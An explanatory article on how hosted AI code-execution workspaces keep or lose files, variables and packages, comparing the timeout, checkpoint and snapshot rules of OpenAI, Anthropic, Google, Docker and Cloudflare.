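# Ephemeral and persistent workspaces in hosted AI code execution

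## What is a workspace, and what is lost when it expires?

Hosted code execution is a service in which a language model writes code and a provider runs it on its own machines. A language model by itself only produces text. It can write a program that adds up a column of sales figures, but another machine has to run the program and send back the total. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer the service alongside their models, and customers use it to clean spreadsheets, draw charts, convert files and test software.

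The provider runs the code inside a container, or sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment with its own files and memory. The workspace is everything the model can use inside that container: files, packages, variables and running programs. Oracle's guide introduces its *Code Interpreter* as "a temporary Python workspace". In an ephemeral workspace, the provider discards the contents by default when a call, a session or an idle period ends. In a persistent workspace, the contents, or a stated part of them, are available again later. Whether something is kept, and after which event it is lost, depends on the kind of content.

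### From text to a running program

A program called the harness sits between the model and the container. A single round goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, with a description of the tools on offer.
2. The model replies with a command, for instance an instruction to run a Python script it has just written.
3. The harness passes the command to the container, which runs it.
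4. Whatever the script printed comes back as text, along with any error messages and a return code (0 means success).
5. The harness adds this text to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then writes another command or answers the user.

A turn is one model response together with the code it runs. A session is a series of turns that share one conversation and usually one workspace. In Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the model normally writes and runs code on Anthropic's servers within a single request, so the customer's application doesn't have to run it.

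Very little passes between the harness and the container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of a hosted service for long-running agents, describes a connection in which the harness sends the container a tool name and an input, and the container returns a string of text. Anything the code does not print stays in the container. A table of a million rows can be in the container's memory while the model sees only the five rows that the script printed.

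The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. Chat products create the appearance of continuity by resending the earlier conversation each time, as *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The text the model can take into account at one time is its context window. On any later turn, it can use only that text and whatever the container still holds.

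### Five places where state can live

State means any information that a later step might need. It can live in five places, and they fail separately.

The most fragile part of a workspace is the memory of its running programs. When a Python process reads a file into a variable named `sales`, the variable exists only in that process. Engineers call the variables, functions and objects that a process holds its "interpreter state". *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs. In one, variables carry over from one turn to the next, while in the other, every turn starts with an empty set of names, and code that refers to an old variable stops with a `NameError`, Python's error for an undefined name. Some systems rely heavily on the first design. *CaveAgent* (2026), for example, keeps its data as variables in a live Python process and leaves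 only a short description of each in the conversation. A web server or database that the model has started also runs in memory, and stops when its process stops.

Files are stored on the container's disk and outlast the program that wrote them. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, the model writes a script to a file and runs it with a shell command. When the script finishes, its variables are lost, but anything it saved to disk is there for the next command. Newer versions can also keep the Python process alive between requests if the customer lets code in the container call other tools.

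Packages are add-on libraries of code. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts them as part of the filesystem, but they are listed separately here because some of them come back automatically. A provider builds each new container from a standard image, so the libraries in that image (more than 420 in Oracle's case) reappear. A package that the model added later is lost, though the model can reinstall it if it has the name and the container has internet access. Anthropic's container has no internet access, so the model cannot download packages there at all. Changed settings, such as an edited configuration file, are lost in the same way as added packages.

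Copies outside the container survive its expiry. An output file that the system copies out is called an artifact. Anthropic's tool captures only the files that a command leaves at the top level of one designated output folder, so a report saved anywhere else stays in the container. A mount makes outside files, such as a code repository or cloud storage, appear as a folder in the container. Changes that an agent makes to remote services are also outside the container, so wiping it does not undo them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Planarian* that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update.

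Files stored outside the workspace are not necessarily permanent. In Anthropic's service for long-running agents, deleting a session also deletes the files it produced, but not files the customer uploaded separately.

The conversation record comes last. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies, the code the model wrote and the text that the code printed. The record can differ from the context window, because when a conversation grows too long, the harness may replace the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. The model then works from the summary, even if the full log still exists somewhere. Anthropic's engineers keep that log in its own store, from which the harness can fetch earlier events. They separated it because their first design put the log, the harness and the sandbox in one container, and when the container failed, the session was lost.

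### Three time limits

The execution limit is the longest that a single piece of code may run. Code that exceeds it stops, but the files in the container normally remain. The model gets an error or a failure code.

The idle timeout is how long a container can go unused before the provider shuts it down. The maximum lifetime is the age at which the provider discards the container, even if it is in use. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, each new call to a session resets the idle clock, but nothing can reset the lifetime clock, which starts when the machine is created. AWS's separate code interpreter also has a maximum lifetime, after which its sessions end "regardless of ongoing activity".

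Whichever clock runs out first decides. If a container starts at time *s*, its last use is at time *u*, the idle timeout is *I* and the maximum lifetime is *L*, then

end = min(*u* + *I*, *s* + *L*).

A container might have an idle timeout of 20 minutes and a maximum lifetime of 8 hours. If it starts at 9:00 and is used every 15 minutes, it lasts until 17:00. If it is last used at 9:10, it expires at 9:30. The provider decides what counts as use. In OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, looking up the container or adding a file to it restarts the idle timeout, so an application could keep a container running without the model doing any work in it.

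### What survives which event

Four events matter for what a workspace keeps: the end of a tool call (one command sent to the container), an idle shutdown, the end of the maximum lifetime, and the start of a new task in a new conversation. A rule from ordinary container software explains most of what happens. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) describes it for Docker, the most familiar such software: restarting a container clears its processes' memory but keeps its files, replacing the container discards both, and storage volumes outside it survive either event. An ephemeral hosted container that goes idle loses both its memory and its files, as if it had been replaced.

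The table gives the usual outcome, but a checkpoint or a snapshot can change it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a container's state that the provider can use to restore that same container. A snapshot is a saved copy of workspace contents from which a new container can start.

| Where the state lives | End of a tool call | Idle shutdown | Maximum lifetime | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter state and running programs | Varies: survives if the next call uses the same process | Lost, unless a checkpoint includes memory | Lost | Starts empty |
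| Files in the container | Survive | Lost, unless the provider has saved them | Lost, unless a snapshot or a saved folder holds them | Absent, unless the container starts from a snapshot |
| Added packages and settings | Survive if they are on disk | As for files; standard libraries return | As for files; standard libraries return | Standard libraries only |
| Copies outside the container | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive, but the harness or user must attach them |
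| Conversation record | Survives | Survives if it is stored outside | Survives if it is stored outside | Usually a new, empty record |

In each row, "ephemeral" and "persistent" describe what happens to one kind of state at one boundary, rather than a whole product. The runtime that May and colleagues call stateless clears the model's variables every turn, but task progress and tool state persist. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a report on the Chinese AI company's sandbox system, describes file edits, added packages and started services that persist between calls but are lost when the sandbox stops or times out.

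A session on AWS can be both persistent and ephemeral. A customer can call the same session again after its machine has gone, but by default it comes back on a new machine with a clean disk. With the option described in AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)*, one chosen folder returns, including any packages installed under it, but programs that were running on the old machine do not. The conversation survives only if the developer has saved it somewhere durable, and AWS's example saves it in that same folder.

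Mastouri and colleagues examined 433 open-source agent applications and found 265 that need to keep conversations, paused work or memories between requests. Of those, 110 would lose them in a replacement, including 99 that would lose them even in a restart. The counts come from reading code and deployment files, but the researchers also ran 12 of the applications, and 14 of the 16 failures they had predicted occurred. Developers packaged these applications themselves, so the counts don't measure how often hosted tools lose data, but developers can easily make the same mistake with those tools.

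### A sales forecast, 45 minutes later

In this invented example, a user's container has an idle timeout of 20 minutes, an execution limit of 5 minutes and a maximum lifetime of 8 hours.

At 14:00 the user uploads `sales.csv`, three years of daily takings from a shop, and asks for a forecast. The harness copies the file into a new container. The model writes a script that removes duplicate rows, prints "1,110 rows read, 14 duplicates removed" and saves the remaining rows as `clean_sales.csv`. The model then installs a forecasting package, fits a forecast, keeps the fitted forecast in a variable and prints predicted totals for the next three months. It also draws a chart, which the harness copies out and shows in the chat. The last command finishes at 14:10, and the user leaves for a meeting.

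At 14:30 the provider shuts the container down. The user comes back at 14:55, 45 minutes after the last command, and asks the model to extend the forecast to six months.

| Item | Where it was | At 14:55 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted forecast | Interpreter state | Gone; the model can fit it again once it has the data |
| `clean_sales.csv` | File in the container | Gone; the model can make it again from the original |
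| Forecasting package | Added package | Gone; the model can reinstall it by name |
| `sales.csv` | File in the container | Gone; the user must upload it again, unless a copy exists outside |
| Cleaning and fitting code | Conversation record | Still there |
| Row counts and three monthly totals | Conversation record | Still there |
| Chart | Artifact outside the container | Still there, as a picture |

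Rebuilding the workspace requires `sales.csv`, because the transcript contains all the steps but only the row count, 1,110, and not the rows themselves. Whether the user has to find the file again depends on the application. An answer on Microsoft's documentation site, *openai response api and code interpreter tool*, recommends uploading each file once to separate file storage and attaching it by its ID to every new container. An application built that way could restore the file to the workspace without asking the user for it.

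Once the data is restored, the model still has to repeat the install, clean and fit steps in order. Dong and colleagues describe this as a general consequence of having no saved process memory, since recovery means replaying every earlier action from the start. The replay may also give a different result. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum, in *Container ids referenced in Completions conversations are retained*, imagines a user who asks for a list of ten random numbers and sees only the first two. Once the container expires, the other eight are lost. Our sales forecast would come out the same if the harness reran the original code exactly and the method involved no randomness. But a model that rewrites the cleaning script, as it must if compaction has replaced the original code with a summary, might treat a missing day differently.

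After the container expires, the transcript still contains the message that `clean_sales.csv` was saved, which was true at 14:05. A model that relies on that message will try to open the file and get an error. In OpenAI's tool the failure comes sooner, because any request that names an expired container fails and the application has to create a new one. Guo and colleagues warn about a similar mismatch when someone restores an earlier environment and the history describes effects that no longer exist.

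*TenonAgent* (2026), a system that removes sandboxes to free memory, sets four conditions for doing so safely between actions. First, the controller, which serves as the harness, must hold the conversation and all progress on the task. Second, each action must run as a fresh process that needs no variables, open shells or servers from earlier ones. Third, every file that a later action needs must be in designated folders that persist. Fourth, the last action must have finished and its outcome must be recorded. If an agent depends on a background server, TenonAgent leaves that agent's sandbox running. The sales session breaks the second condition because its fitted forecast was held in a variable, and the third because its files were not in a persistent folder. If the model had saved the fitted forecast to a persistent folder, it could have reinstalled one package at 14:55 and produced the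 six-month figures without an upload.

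## How did the early hosted tools expire, and why?

The 20-minute idle timeout in the sales example is OpenAI's actual rule for its containers, and it probably dates from May 2025. Earlier versions of OpenAI's tool had different time limits, one of them unpublished, and Anthropic and Google each set their own.

### ChatGPT in 2023: a limit without a number

OpenAI announced its code interpreter in March 2023 as one of the first plugins, or add-on tools, for ChatGPT. The announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, described a Python interpreter in a firewalled sandbox with "some ephemeral disk space". Code ran in a "persistent session" that was "alive for the duration of a chat conversation (with an upper-bound timeout)". Variables therefore carried over within a chat, but OpenAI did not promise to keep files or say how long the timeout was. Its first user studies had suggested that the main uses were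 mathematical problems, data analysis and file conversion, which people can usually finish in one sitting.

Users learned about the timeout when it happened. ChatGPT showed a notice that the chat "has timed out" and that "previous files, links, and code blocks below may not work as expected". In the forum thread *This gpt-4 Code Interpreter beta has timed out*, one user reported seeing it five to ten times while working in an airport and switching between a laptop and a phone. The user kept uploading the same data files until ChatGPT's message cap stopped the work, then asked OpenAI to publish the conditions that trigger a timeout, which nobody in the thread could supply.

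Several chats could also share one workspace. One contributor to the thread uploaded a file in one chat, opened a new chat and found the file there. Another quoted someone who had reportedly helped build the tool as saying that OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox, so files from several chats could mix on its disk, although the rest of each chat's state stayed separate. A security researcher's post from early 2024, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, described the same arrangement. Sessions reset after some idle time, but users could not tell exactly when and could not force a reset.

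OpenAI's help pages are still vague about how long files and sessions last. *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages* warns that generated files "expire quickly". *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, updated in 2026, describes a "stateful" notebook but gives no session length.

### The Assistants API: one hour

OpenAI first published a session length in late 2023, for the Assistants API, an interface that let other companies' software use OpenAI's models and stored each conversation as a "thread". Soon after the launch, Landon's *Assistants Code Intepreter API* quoted the help article that set the terms. Each Code Interpreter session cost $0.03 and was active for one hour by default, and OpenAI's developer documentation gave the same terms. Further calls in the same thread during that hour cost nothing extra, but two threads that used the tool at the same time counted as two sessions. Microsoft's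 *Azure OpenAI Assistants Code Interpreter (Preview)* gives the same one-hour default for the version on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI shut the Assistants API down on August 26, 2026, and its *Assistants API (v2) FAQ* now lists the terms as a historical reference.

The phrase "active by default for one hour" does not specify what happens when the hour ends. A developer in the thread *Code interpreter session expires after an hour, what next?* reported that an assistant generated documents at first but, after an hour, replied that it was having technical issues. Sending new messages to the same conversation thread did not start a new session, and the developer was willing to pay for one but found no way to buy it. The developer eventually worked around this by recording when each session began and, after an hour, moving the conversation to a new thread with a description of what the old one had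 covered. On OpenAI's forum, another user, who wanted the session to last overnight, reported losing access to uploaded files after about an hour and having trouble even with files uploaded again.

Both reports come from users and concern the same weakness. After an hour, the conversation was still there but the workspace was gone, and the service did not reliably connect the old conversation to a new workspace.

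### Google's tool: 30 seconds

Google added code execution to the Gemini API on June 27, 2024. *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2* (Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman, 2024) describes a sandbox with no internet connection and a few numerical libraries. Google charged only for the model's output text, not for the sandbox.

Google's published time limit for Gemini code execution applied to each run of code. BoltAI's *Gemini Code Execution*, a guide for a third-party chat application written when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the leading model, reproduces Google's early limits of 30 seconds per run and no file input or output. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* lists the same two limits. In the September 2026 version of Google's *Code execution*, the tool accepts uploaded files and returns charts but still limits each run to 30 seconds. If the code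 fails, the model may rewrite it up to five times.

Google's documentation does not mention a container that a later request could rejoin. A follow-up request refers to the earlier conversation, and developers cannot install their own libraries. Expiry hardly matters to them because Google never offered a workspace they could return to.

### May 2025: containers with names

OpenAI released the next version on May 21, 2025, in the Responses API, the successor to the Assistants API (*New tools and features in the Responses API*, 2025). The container became a separate object with its own ID, and developers could create it, inspect it, add files to it and delete it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates its new Responses API rapidly with MCP support* reported at the time that the price was still $0.03 per session.

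Anthropic's first code execution tool carries the version date May 22, 2025. According to archived documentation, its containers expired one hour after creation, whether or not they were in use. Each response included the container's ID and exact expiration time. A developer could send the ID with the next request to reach the same files, but after the hour the tool returned a `container_expired` error. Each container had 1 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk, and Anthropic charged $0.05 per session-hour with a five-minute minimum. The company has since moved to containers that can last 30 days.

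OpenAI's containers instead expired after 20 minutes of inactivity. By the documented rule, one would have lasted through two hours of continuous work, while Anthropic's would have expired after the first hour. But someone whose 50-minute session included a half-hour call would have lost OpenAI's container and kept Anthropic's.

| Tool | Limit and dates | Clock runs from | Charge for the workspace |
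|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT code interpreter | Unpublished timeout, from March 2023 | Last use, as far as users could tell | None separately |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 1 hour by default, late 2023 to August 2026 | Start of the session | $0.03 per session |
| Google Gemini API | 30 seconds per run, from the Gemini 1.5 period to at least September 2026 | Start of each run | None |
| Anthropic's first tool | 1 hour, May 2025 | Creation of the container | $0.05 per hour, 5-minute minimum |
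| OpenAI Responses API | 20 minutes, 2025 to at least November 2026 | Last use | $0.03 per container, then $0.03 per 20 minutes from March 31, 2026 (smallest size) |

### OpenAI's 20-minute rule, step by step

OpenAI sets out the rule in its code interpreter guide:

1. Every container has a field, `last_active_at`, that records when something last used it.
2. Any operation on the container updates that field. Looking the container up counts, and so does adding or deleting a file. If the last operation is at 10:00, the container expires at 10:20, but a file upload at 10:15 moves the expiry to 10:35.
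3. After 20 minutes without an operation the container expires. OpenAI discards its files and everything in its memory, including Python objects. A record of the container's metadata remains visible.
4. Any later request that tries to use the expired container fails.
5. The developer creates a new container, uploads the files again and has the model repeat whatever work it needs.

A developer cannot reactivate an expired container because its data is gone. According to OpenAI's data policy, containers write to "ephemeral block storage", a temporary disk, and OpenAI deletes their data at expiry. The metadata shows that a container existed but does not include its contents. OpenAI therefore tells developers to download any files they need while the container is active.

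The tool also has an automatic mode, in which OpenAI reuses a container from earlier in the conversation if it is still active and otherwise creates a new one. Files in the model's input go into the container automatically, but files that the model made in an old container do not automatically carry over to a new one.

The 20-minute limit probably dates from the launch on May 21, 2025. The guide gives no start date, but a sample container record that a user posted in a later forum thread has a 20-minute timeout and a creation time that converts to that day. In November 2026, OpenAI's documentation still included the limit and the advice to treat containers as ephemeral and keep all related data on one's own systems.

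### Keeping a container alive

Users on OpenAI's developer forum report that some developers keep a container from expiring by having a program look it up every few minutes (polling). OpenAI has not documented this behaviour.

In *What is the best practice for keeping containers alive?*, a developer reported polling a container every five minutes so that an agent could return to it in later calls. This worked in the short term, but containers still seemed to expire after about 24 hours. Someone replied that a cheap model could run a trivial script in the container every ten minutes or so, at a cost of about $0.00005 in text each time, but suspected that OpenAI would not like the pattern. The first developer also reported the 24-hour figure in *"Container is expired" error in OpenAI Responses API Stream*, so the two threads amount to one observation. OpenAI's guide contains no 24-hour limit.

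Other users lost containers much sooner. In the thread *Container Expiring (last_active_at < 60 sec) during o3 Deep Research Background Mode*, a developer was using one of OpenAI's research models to write long reports with charts. When a report took more than about 30 minutes, the container tended to expire before the model finished, even though the container's last recorded activity was under 30 seconds old. The developer was already polling and could not set the timeout above 20 minutes. A second user reported losing containers within three minutes of the start of a call.

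One contributor concluded that the problem was a bug, because the last-activity time would have been older if the research model had simply stopped using the container. A later reply asked affected users for recent request IDs to debug the problem. An unpublished maximum lifetime could explain containers lost after a day, but it can't easily explain one lost three minutes into a call, unless that container was much older than the call. The short failures look like faults, and they meant that developers could follow the documented rule exactly and still lose their files.

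### When containers began to cost money by the minute

While OpenAI charged a flat $0.03 per container, polling was nearly free. If the 24-hour report is right, a developer could keep a small container going for a month by replacing it daily, for about $0.90. But developers also paid the full fee for containers they didn't need. In the thread *Responses API* (2025), a developer complained that the service kept creating containers and charging for them, and that these charges were 55% of one project's total bill. By November 17, 2025, OpenAI's support staff had passed the complaint to engineers as a bug.

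On March 31, 2026, OpenAI began charging for each 20 minutes a container exists. OpenAI's *API Pricing* showed the old and new schemes together. The thread *Responses API Container Duration Metrics* reproduces the email announcing the change, with prices per 20 minutes from $0.03 for a container with 1 GB of memory to $1.92 for one with 64 GB. OpenAI's *Flagship models* still listed these prices in September 2026. In the email, OpenAI explained the change by saying that its containers could now install libraries over the internet, run several programming languages and support more complex agent work.

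Another user in the thread suggested that OpenAI had noticed developers keeping containers alive and found a way to bill for it. This is a guess, as the email did not mention polling. Running the same small container continuously now costs $64.80 a month, as another user calculated (three 20-minute periods an hour, 24 hours a day, for 30 days). One developer responded by giving each job a new container instead of sharing one between jobs, and trying to finish each job within 20 minutes.

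### Why so short?

OpenAI's guide doesn't explain its 20-minute limit, and Anthropic's first documentation doesn't explain its one-hour limit. Four reasons are plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

OpenAI has said that one purpose of the sandbox is to separate customers from one another, but it has not given this as a reason for the sandbox's expiry. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* describes a note from OpenAI, found inside the early ChatGPT sandbox, telling users that the company had allocated the system "just for you". In the conference talk *From fork() to Fleet*, Abhishek Bhardwaj (2026), an engineer who works on OpenAI's infrastructure for agents, explained that many users' sandboxes share one physical machine, and code that escapes from its sandbox could expose another user's data. He recommended stronger isolation by running each sandbox as a small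 virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. To keep customers separate, the provider must wipe a container before anyone else uses the same space, but it does not have to do so after 20 minutes. A shorter life does leave less time for an attack and fewer files to steal.

The most likely reason is the cost of idle machines, though this is an inference. Users suggested it early on. One supposed in 2023 that OpenAI had to recycle each user's machine for other people, and a contributor to the thread about overnight sessions pointed to the number of requests OpenAI handles. Under a flat fee, the provider paid for each extra hour of a container's life, so it had a good reason to end the container early. But since March 2026 customers have paid for every 20 minutes and the timeout has not changed, so the cost to OpenAI can't be the whole explanation now. An idle container may still take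 up memory that another customer could use, even when its owner is paying for it. A timeout also protects customers who forget to delete a container, since a 64 GB one left running would cost $138 a day.

OpenAI's data policy says that container data is deleted when the container expires, but it does not say that OpenAI chose the 20-minute limit for the sake of privacy. OpenAI's other practices suggest that privacy was not the main motive. The Assistants API wiped its code sessions after an hour but kept uploaded files until a user deleted them, and the Responses API keeps responses for at least 30 days by default.

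OpenAI offers approved organisations an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, which excludes their content from its monitoring logs and limits what else it stores. In the thread *Responses Api does not support Code interpreter tool if Zero Data Retention*, users with this arrangement reported that they could not use the code interpreter in the Responses API, although it had worked in the Assistants API. One of them thought the container's 20-minute life was too long for the arrangement, but this doesn't fit well with the Assistants API, whose sessions lasted longer.

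The last possible reason for expiry, also an inference, is that it provided a known starting state. With nothing left over from earlier work, the same code is more likely to behave the same way. ChatGPT gave each user a single sandbox, and Embrace The Red reported that customised versions of ChatGPT made by third parties could read and overwrite files the same user had left there in other chats, until OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024. The idle reset eventually cleared those files, but users could not predict or choose when. The researcher recommended that OpenAI use a separate container for every session, which gives each task a clean start however long the container lasts.

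In these documents, neither OpenAI, Anthropic nor Google presented expiry as a limit on what a model could pursue over time. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it wanted to keep AI-written code from having "unintended side-effects in the real world". Its measures for the code interpreter were a secured environment, a block on internet access and resource limits on each session. The timeout could count as a resource limit, but OpenAI did not describe it that way. Anthropic came closest by listing the one-hour expiry under "Networking and security", next to the ban on internet access and the isolation from other containers, but it gave no explanation. Google mentioned only the lack of internet access. By 2026 Bhardwaj was describing expiry as a defect. He compared an ephemeral sandbox to a laptop that loses its owner's work every time the lid closes, and explained how to save the disk.

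## How is a container kept or restored between turns?

By 2026, providers had four ways to carry a workspace from one turn to the next. An application can reattach to a container that is still running. The provider can send an idle container regular keep-alive signals so that it does not expire. The provider can also save the container, shut it down and restore it when the next request arrives. An application can also start a new container from a saved copy of an old one's contents. All four methods preserve files, but variables and running programs are often lost.

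### Reattaching by identifier

Every container has an ID. In Anthropic's code execution tool, each request runs in a new container unless the application passes back the ID from an earlier response. Anthropic illustrates this with two requests:

1. The application asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a random number to the file `/tmp/number.txt`. The request has no container ID, so Anthropic starts a new container, and Claude creates the file there.
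2. The response includes the container's ID, which the application stores.
3. The application sends a second request with that ID, asking Claude to read the number from `/tmp/number.txt` and calculate its square.
4. Anthropic runs the request in the same container, where Claude finds the file.

The second request does not include the text of the first. Claude gets the file's location from the new instruction and the number from the disk, so the container is the only link between the two requests. If the application left out the container ID, Claude would look for the file in a new container and not find it. Rerunning the first step would produce a different random number.

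An application may need the container ID even within a turn. Anthropic sometimes pauses a long turn and returns an unfinished response, which the application sends back so that Claude can continue. If the application omits the ID, the rest of the turn runs in a new container without the files from before the pause. When code in the container is waiting for a result from one of the customer's tools, Anthropic rejects any request that lacks the ID.

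Reattaching to a container preserves the most because the container has not shut down. Files, added packages and background programs are still there, but variables remain only if the process holding them is still running.

Developers also use an ID to refer to OpenAI's hosted shell containers, introduced in early 2026. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave its models a shell, or text command line, inside a container. The older code interpreter ran only Python, while the shell can also run Go or Java programs and start a web server. Xu and colleagues advise developers to put large inputs in the container's files or in a small database, so that the model reads only the rows it needs instead of a whole spreadsheet. This saves space in the context window, but more of the task's data is lost when the container expires.

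With OpenAI's *Shell*, developers can use `container_auto` to have OpenAI provide a container for the request, or `container_reference` to name an existing one. To continue earlier work, the application passes the container's ID and the ID of the previous response, which restores the conversation. Google's service for agents separates the container from the conversation in the same way. The application needs both to continue the work, because the conversation refers to files in the container and records how they were made.

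Xu and colleagues say that the container provides "persistent runtime context", but it lasts only while the container is active. The example in OpenAI's shell guide sets the same 20-minute idle timeout as the code interpreter, and OpenAI deletes the data when the container expires. The workspace therefore persists between requests only if the container is not idle for 20 minutes.

The same ID doesn't always lead to the same machine. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, has two command-line tools that run in separate environments even when they receive the same ID. The tools share saved files, but a server the model starts with one is presumably not running for the other. Anthropic warns of a related problem. When a customer adds its own command-line tool, Claude may act as if the customer's machine and Anthropic's container shared files and variables,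 so Anthropic recommends explaining the difference in the model's instructions.

### Keep-alives from the provider

The developers who polled OpenAI's containers in 2025 were keeping them alive themselves. OpenAI takes over this job in its Agents API, which *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced as a public beta on September 10, 2026. OpenAI runs the same harness that is behind its coding agent Codex, and offers a hosted sandbox on the infrastructure that Codex and ChatGPT use. The company wrote that useful agents need infrastructure that can keep them running "reliably for days".

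OpenAI documents the life of a hosted sandbox as follows:

1. The application creates a session, and OpenAI sets up a separate workspace for it. Setup installs the packages the application has listed, copies in its files and runs any setup commands. If a setup command fails, the agent does not start.
2. The agent works through one or more turns, and its files persist between them for as long as the sandbox exists.
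3. Between turns, the connected sandbox continues to receive keep-alives, so a user's absence does not by itself start the countdown to expiry.
4. If both activity and keep-alives stop for an hour, OpenAI can delete the sandbox. Customers cannot change this timeout.
5. After expiry, the application has to create a new session and supply the inputs again.

OpenAI says only that it "can" delete the sandbox after the hour, so a developer can't count on the workspace surviving longer than that, or on the data being gone. OpenAI advises customers to delete a session when they have finished with it.

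Keep-alives prevent a shutdown, so packages and running programs should remain along with the files, although OpenAI explicitly promises only the files. Variables remain only if the next turn uses the same Python process. In the sales forecast example, the user who came back after 45 minutes would still have `clean_sales.csv` and the forecasting package.

The drawback is cost. OpenAI charges its standard container rates for these sandboxes, and if it bills for idle time, keeping the smallest one from 5 p.m. to 8 a.m. would cost $1.35.

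Some services instead let the customer change when a container expires. According to Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes*, by default containers expire an hour after they start. A developer can set a longer period at the start or extend it later with a command, for instance by 30 minutes, but no extension can move the expiry past 24 hours after creation.

### Checkpoint and restore in Anthropic's tool

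A checkpoint removes the need to keep an idle machine running. Anthropic's containers now work like this:

1. After about five minutes without activity, Anthropic checkpoints the container.
2. The application later sends a request with the container's ID.
3. Anthropic restores the container and runs the request in it.
4. This works until 30 days after the container's creation. From then on, any request with that ID returns an error, and the application must send the request again without the ID to get a new, empty container.

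A container expires 30 days after it is created, no matter how often the application uses it. Each response has an `expires_at` field, which gave the exact time of expiry in Anthropic's first version of the tool. The field now gives an earlier time that keeps moving forward and doesn't show the 30-day limit. An application that still treats it as the deadline would abandon containers that have weeks left.

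In the sales forecast example, the last command finished at 14:10, so Anthropic would checkpoint the container at about 14:15. At 14:55 the application would send the extended request with the container's ID, and `clean_sales.csv` would still be there without a second upload. The forecasting package would have to be one of Anthropic's standard libraries, since Claude can't install others.

Files and the standard libraries are available again after a container is restored from a checkpoint. Anthropic does not say whether background programs, such as a database that Claude started, also resume, so it is safer to have Claude check for them and restart them if necessary.

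To restore a container weeks later, the provider has to store the customer's data in the meantime. Anthropic keeps container data, including uploaded files and outputs, for up to 30 days. OpenAI deletes code interpreter and shell data when the container expires, so it keeps the data for less time, but customers can't recover it afterward.

### Variables and the 90-second limit

Whether variables persist in Anthropic's tool depends on the version. In the basic August 2025 version, variables are lost when a script ends. The January 2026 version added persistent interpreter state together with programmatic tool calling, in which code inside the container calls the customer's other tools. For example, a script could look up the orders of 50 shoppers one at a time and print only the total. The Python process has to stay open while it waits for each result, which probably explains why the two features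 were released together.

According to Anthropic's documentation, variables then last from one request to the next, so the number in the two-request example could stay in a variable instead of a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts the newer versions of the tool but supports neither feature.

Variables probably survive a checkpoint, as they do a quick follow-up request, though Anthropic doesn't explicitly say so. Restoring a container is one way of reusing it, and Anthropic mentions no exception for containers that have been idle. Still, results that take a long time to compute are safer in a file.

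In programmatic tool calling, Claude sends Python to the open process in blocks called cells. Each cell can run for up to 90 seconds of elapsed time. A cell that runs longer returns a normal result with a non-zero return code and a timeout message. The whole tool call has a separate limit, and exceeding it produces a different error. Anthropic does not publish the length of that limit. The May 2026 version runs the same way as the January one, except that its description includes the 90-second limit so that Claude can plan for it.

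Suppose Claude has to process 12 files that take 20 seconds each. A single cell would need 240 seconds, exceed the cell time limit and fail. Claude could instead process four files in each of three 80-second cells, keeping a running total in a variable between them. Persistent variables don't help with a single three-minute calculation that can't be split, but Claude could run that as an ordinary script with a shell command, subject to the limit on the whole tool call.

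Other companies sell the same feature. Cloudflare lets developers create a "code context" in which variables and imported libraries carry over from call to call. In its example, the first call loads a sales table and adds a profit margin column, and the second averages the margins by region without reloading the table. Variables also carry over between tool calls in Google's code sandbox for agents, and the developer sets the sandbox's lifetime when creating it.

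### Stopping and resuming at Google, Docker and Cloudflare

Google now offers a workspace that users can return to, which its original Gemini tool lacked. *Environments in managed agents* describes Linux sandboxes that Google saves and stops after 15 minutes of inactivity. Google keeps each sandbox for seven days after its last use, and an application can resume it by passing its ID. Google calls the saved copy a snapshot, but it is a checkpoint in the sense used here because the same sandbox is restored. Files, installed packages and copied code repositories are kept. Google doesn't mention variables or running programs, so developers should assume they are lost.

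Google's seven-day limit restarts with each use, while Anthropic's 30-day limit does not. An application that leaves a container unused for ten days can still restore it at Anthropic, but Google will have deleted it and will return a "not found" error. An application that uses a container every few days for two months will still have it at Google, which sets no maximum age, but will lose it at Anthropic after 30 days.

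In *Antigravity Managed Agent*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reported that the agent's basic tools, such as reading a file or running code, began to fail with a "401 unauthorized" error about an hour after creation. This was well before the seven days were over. The error means that authentication failed, so the files may still have been there even though the agent couldn't reach them. This is a single report about a service that Google still labels a preview, but it resembles the early expiries that OpenAI's users reported.

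Docker saves more than Google says its own service does. Stopping one of Docker's cloud sandboxes preserves memory and files, so variables and running programs should be restored when the sandbox resumes. The resumed sandbox has the same ID and a new time limit, and Docker doesn't charge for computing while it is stopped. When a sandbox reaches its time limit, Docker by default stops it if it can be resumed and deletes it otherwise. A developer can instead ask for deletion or an immediate restart. Docker also offers experimental storage volumes that exist separately from any sandbox, but a sandbox that uses one can't be stopped and resumed.

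Cloudflare's sandboxes have names instead of assigned IDs. Each one goes to sleep when idle and wakes when a request arrives for its name. In April 2026, the company was about to start automatically saving a sandbox's whole disk when it goes to sleep, and it planned to save memory later too. Until then, developers could back up and restore chosen folders, which Cloudflare said took two seconds in a case where rebuilding took 30.

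### Starting a new container from a snapshot

One snapshot can start any number of new containers, each with an independent copy of the saved contents. Cloudflare gives the example of four agents working in parallel from the same saved state. For instance, each agent could try a different fix for the same bug without waiting for the code to download and install again.

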